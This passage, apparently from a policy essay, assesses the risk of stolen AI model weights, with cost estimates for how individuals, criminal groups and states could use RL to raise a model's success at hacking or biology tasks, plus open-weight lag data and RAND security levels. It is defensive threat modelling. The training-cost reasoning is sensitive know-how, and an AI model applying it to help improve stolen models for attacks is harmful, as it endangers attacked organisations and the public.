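Criminals who steal credentials can use a model but don't get its weights. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, cites Google investigators who found that such thieves had run up bills of as much as $1 million before the victims cut them off. That sum would buy nearly 12,000 attempts at a full-length network attack with Claude Opus 4.6, at the $85 per attempt that UK AISI paid. A thief could find many rare successes this way, but could not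 retrain the model and would lose access once the victim noticed.

Distillation, which copies a model by training another on its outputs, is also different from stealing its weights. In September 2026, three US security agencies warned that six China-based AI companies had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

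Someone distilling a model without its weights can train a second model only on what the original writes. If the original succeeds at a hazardous task 1% of the time, collecting 64 successes takes about 6,400 requests, and the developer may refuse them or notice the pattern. A thief with the weights can collect those successes in private and then run RL on the original model. But distillation can teach the second model skills it lacked, so guarding the weights doesn't stop a closed model's abilities from spreading.

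### What three kinds of holder could afford

The earlier cost model gives a rough idea of which starting rates different holders could afford to raise. It assumed 40,000 attempts at a starting rate of 1%, proportionally more at lower rates, and weight updates that add a quarter to the cost. If a is the cost of one attempt and B is the holder's computing budget, the lowest affordable starting rate is

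p = 500a / B

The budgets in the table are assumptions. A dash means the holder couldn't afford to train the model from any lower success rate to 50%, the target in the cost model.

| Holder | Computing budget | Attempts cost $0.10 | Attempts cost $10 | Attempts cost $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | $5,000 | 1% | – | – |
| Criminal group | $1 million | 0.005% | 0.5% | – |
| State | $100 million | 0.00005% | 0.005% | 0.5% |

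These figures show what each holder could pay for if training worked, which it often doesn't. They apply only if the holder also has suitable practice tasks, a reliable verifier and the skill to run the training. The lowest figure is far below the success rate of roughly 0.005% from which Qu's Gemma model improved.

**An individual** who is a competent machine-learning engineer could plausibly raise a 1% success rate on short hacking tasks that a program can check, because public capture-the-flag exercises provide both tasks and a way to check answers. The individual could not afford to train on long network attacks. In biology, an individual without a laboratory could train only on written tasks and would not know whether the answers worked.

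**A well-funded criminal group** could probably start training from a success rate of about 0.5% on attacks that cost $10 per attempt. This assumes it already has hackers who can build copies of real systems to practise on and tell whether an attack succeeded. It might have to hire people who can run RL. Counting only computing costs, training from that rate would pay for itself after about 505 successes, so it would suit a group that attacks many companies. The credential thefts suggest that some criminals currently find it easier to resell access to models.

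**A state** could start from much lower rates, and could even improve a model that never succeeds, so a low or zero score is little reassurance about what a determined state could achieve. Its experts could write demonstrations, design easier versions of a task and check unfinished work, and these inputs raised success rates from zero in several experiments. If the model lacked knowledge because its developer had filtered the training data, as in *Deep Ignorance*, government scientists could supply the missing text. A state may also have laboratories, although slow experiments would still limit it.

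These limits apply only while each holder works alone. If the weights become public, a skilled team can train the model and publish the result, and an individual then only needs to download it. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models. After a public leak, the developer has to consider what the most capable person willing to share their work could do.

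### How much a stolen model adds

A theft adds little danger if the thief could have trained an open-weight model to the same level. Wallace and colleagues used this argument when they assessed gpt-oss. They gave more weight to comparisons with existing models than OpenAI had for earlier releases, because a developer can do little after releasing the weights. With web browsing, their trained version of gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher on SecureBio's biology tests than DeepSeek R1-0528, an existing open-weight model. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available.

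The rival models had not received the same training, so the true difference may have been smaller. The same problem arises with a stolen model. A fair comparison is between the stolen model after training and the best open-weight model after similar training, but evaluators seldom measure either.

The lag between open and closed models is a rough substitute. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model for hacking, performed about as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. This is close to UK AISI's July estimate of 4 to 7 months for earlier open-weight models. Epoch AI also found that the lag across all abilities averaged four months from January to May 2026, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

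The lag varies between tasks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known security flaws but trailed both at developing exploits. *How far behind are open models* argues that the lag is almost twice as long as it appears on public benchmarks.

Open-weight models are already good enough at some attacks that stealing a closed model would add little. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

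The six-month lag between closed and open-weight models can be expressed as a difference in training cost. If the odds of success double every two months, as in the earlier safety buffer example, and a closed model succeeds 1% of the time, the best open-weight model succeeds about 0.13% of the time. At $10 per attempt, further training would cost $500,000 in computing for the closed model and about $4 million for the open one. Stealing the closed model would put the attack within reach of a criminal group with $1 million, but would make less difference to a state.

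Stealing a model gives a thief a bigger advantage over using an open-weight model if the open-weight model lacks a necessary skill, because spending more on attempts with it might then achieve nothing. The advantage is also bigger if the stolen model is unreleased. Published estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones compare released models, so they understate how far ahead an unreleased model could be.

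A secret theft also helps attackers without helping defenders. UK AISI describes the lag as time in which defenders can use the best closed models to prepare, before similar abilities become available without safeguards. A thief can start using a stolen model immediately. When a developer publishes weights, defenders get them too. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against a break-in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that a defence that stops one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, called this overstated because attackers change tactics faster than organisations such as hospitals can respond.

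### Why small additions accumulate

A weakness of comparing a model with existing ones is that every release or leak changes the baseline for the next one. Suppose each new open-weight model raises the odds of completing an attack by half. The first raises the success rate from 1% to 1.5%, which looks negligible. After ten releases, the success rate is 37%, even though each release raised the odds by the same proportion.

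A developer could avoid this problem by also comparing each model with those available on a fixed date, or by setting an absolute limit on the abilities it will risk losing to theft or a leak. An absolute limit is easier to justify while no open-weight model can reach it, even with further training, because once other developers' open-weight models have passed it, guarding one more model does little to prevent harm.

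The argument can also become circular if several developers each guard their weights loosely because a thief could steal a similar model from one of the others. Developers can avoid this by comparing their model only with models that anyone can already download.

### RAND's security levels

The most widely used scale for protecting weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the American research organisation RAND. In it, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels according to the attackers that a developer could probably stop:

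- **SL1:** amateurs.
- **SL2:** professional hackers who make opportunistic attempts.
- **SL3:** organised cybercriminals and insiders.
- **SL4:** ordinary operations by the most capable state hacking organisations.
- **SL5:** those organisations' highest-priority operations.

Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises a report co-written by the security company's chief executive. According to the summary, the report identifies 38 distinct ways to steal weights and estimates which attackers could use each one. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a set of slides for a talk, lists methods other than hacking, such as bribery, extortion and getting a spy hired. It also argues that market forces alone won't lead companies to protect themselves well enough. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their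 laptops, although companies are increasingly confining the weights to data centres.

Two later documents build on the 2024 levels. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn the highest level into detailed requirements for AI data centres. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to the methods developers use to improve their models. It defines five levels of its own and lists 44 ways those methods could leak. They are harder to protect than weights because knowledge of them is spread across code, documents and people, and some of it can leak in a short conversation.

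If training methods leaked, weights that are already public or stolen would become more dangerous. A criminal group that can pay for computing but doesn't know how to train a large model would benefit most. A developer that guards only its weights may therefore overestimate how hard it would be for a thief to improve them.

Developers have made few firm commitments to protect weights against attackers who would train them further. Anthropic's policy comes closest, but its standard for stolen or modified weights is only a recommendation for the whole industry. The US government's voluntary reviews cover certain closed models for hacking risk but apparently not open-weight ones, The Next Web reported in August 2026. A stolen model adds danger only if it outperforms the open-weight models already available, so the reviews would miss the models needed for that comparison.

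### Which performance should decide the level of security

The simplest policy is to secure weights according to the model's measured performance. It uses results the developer already has and avoids paying for protection against improvements that may never happen. The evidence partly supports this policy, since the gpt-oss trial barely raised hacking scores and many experiments that began at low success rates produced little improvement.

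However, the developer has only one chance to prevent the theft, and after that the thief can choose when and how to train the model. GLM-5.3 shows how much can change without a new base model. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes its developer, Z.ai, as saying that it has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". Z.ai announced it in August, two months after releasing GLM-5.2. Z.ai had its own data and an experienced team, so its result is a better guide to what a state or a rival company could do than to what an individual could.

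Test scores are also a poor guide to the value of an unfinished model. The thieves at Fireworks accessed models that customers were still training. Those models may have scored badly on any test at that point, but someone with enough computing power could continue the training. A developer that waits for the finished model's scores before improving security leaves every earlier version exposed.

Developers should therefore secure weights according to what each potential thief could plausibly achieve with further training. If a criminal group could make the model reliable at an attack with $1 million of training, the developer needs at least SL3, even if the model now succeeds only 1% of the time. If only a state could do so, the developer would need SL4 or SL5, because SL3 would keep out the criminals but not the state.

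If open-weight models keep catching up in about six months, most of a stolen model's advantage will disappear in that time, unless the thief's training keeps it ahead for longer. The developer therefore doesn't have to predict training methods decades ahead. A reasonable way to judge the risk is to estimate what each likely thief could achieve with the stolen model before an open-weight model with the same training could do as well. Where an open-weight model can already do as well, stronger security would prevent little additional harm.
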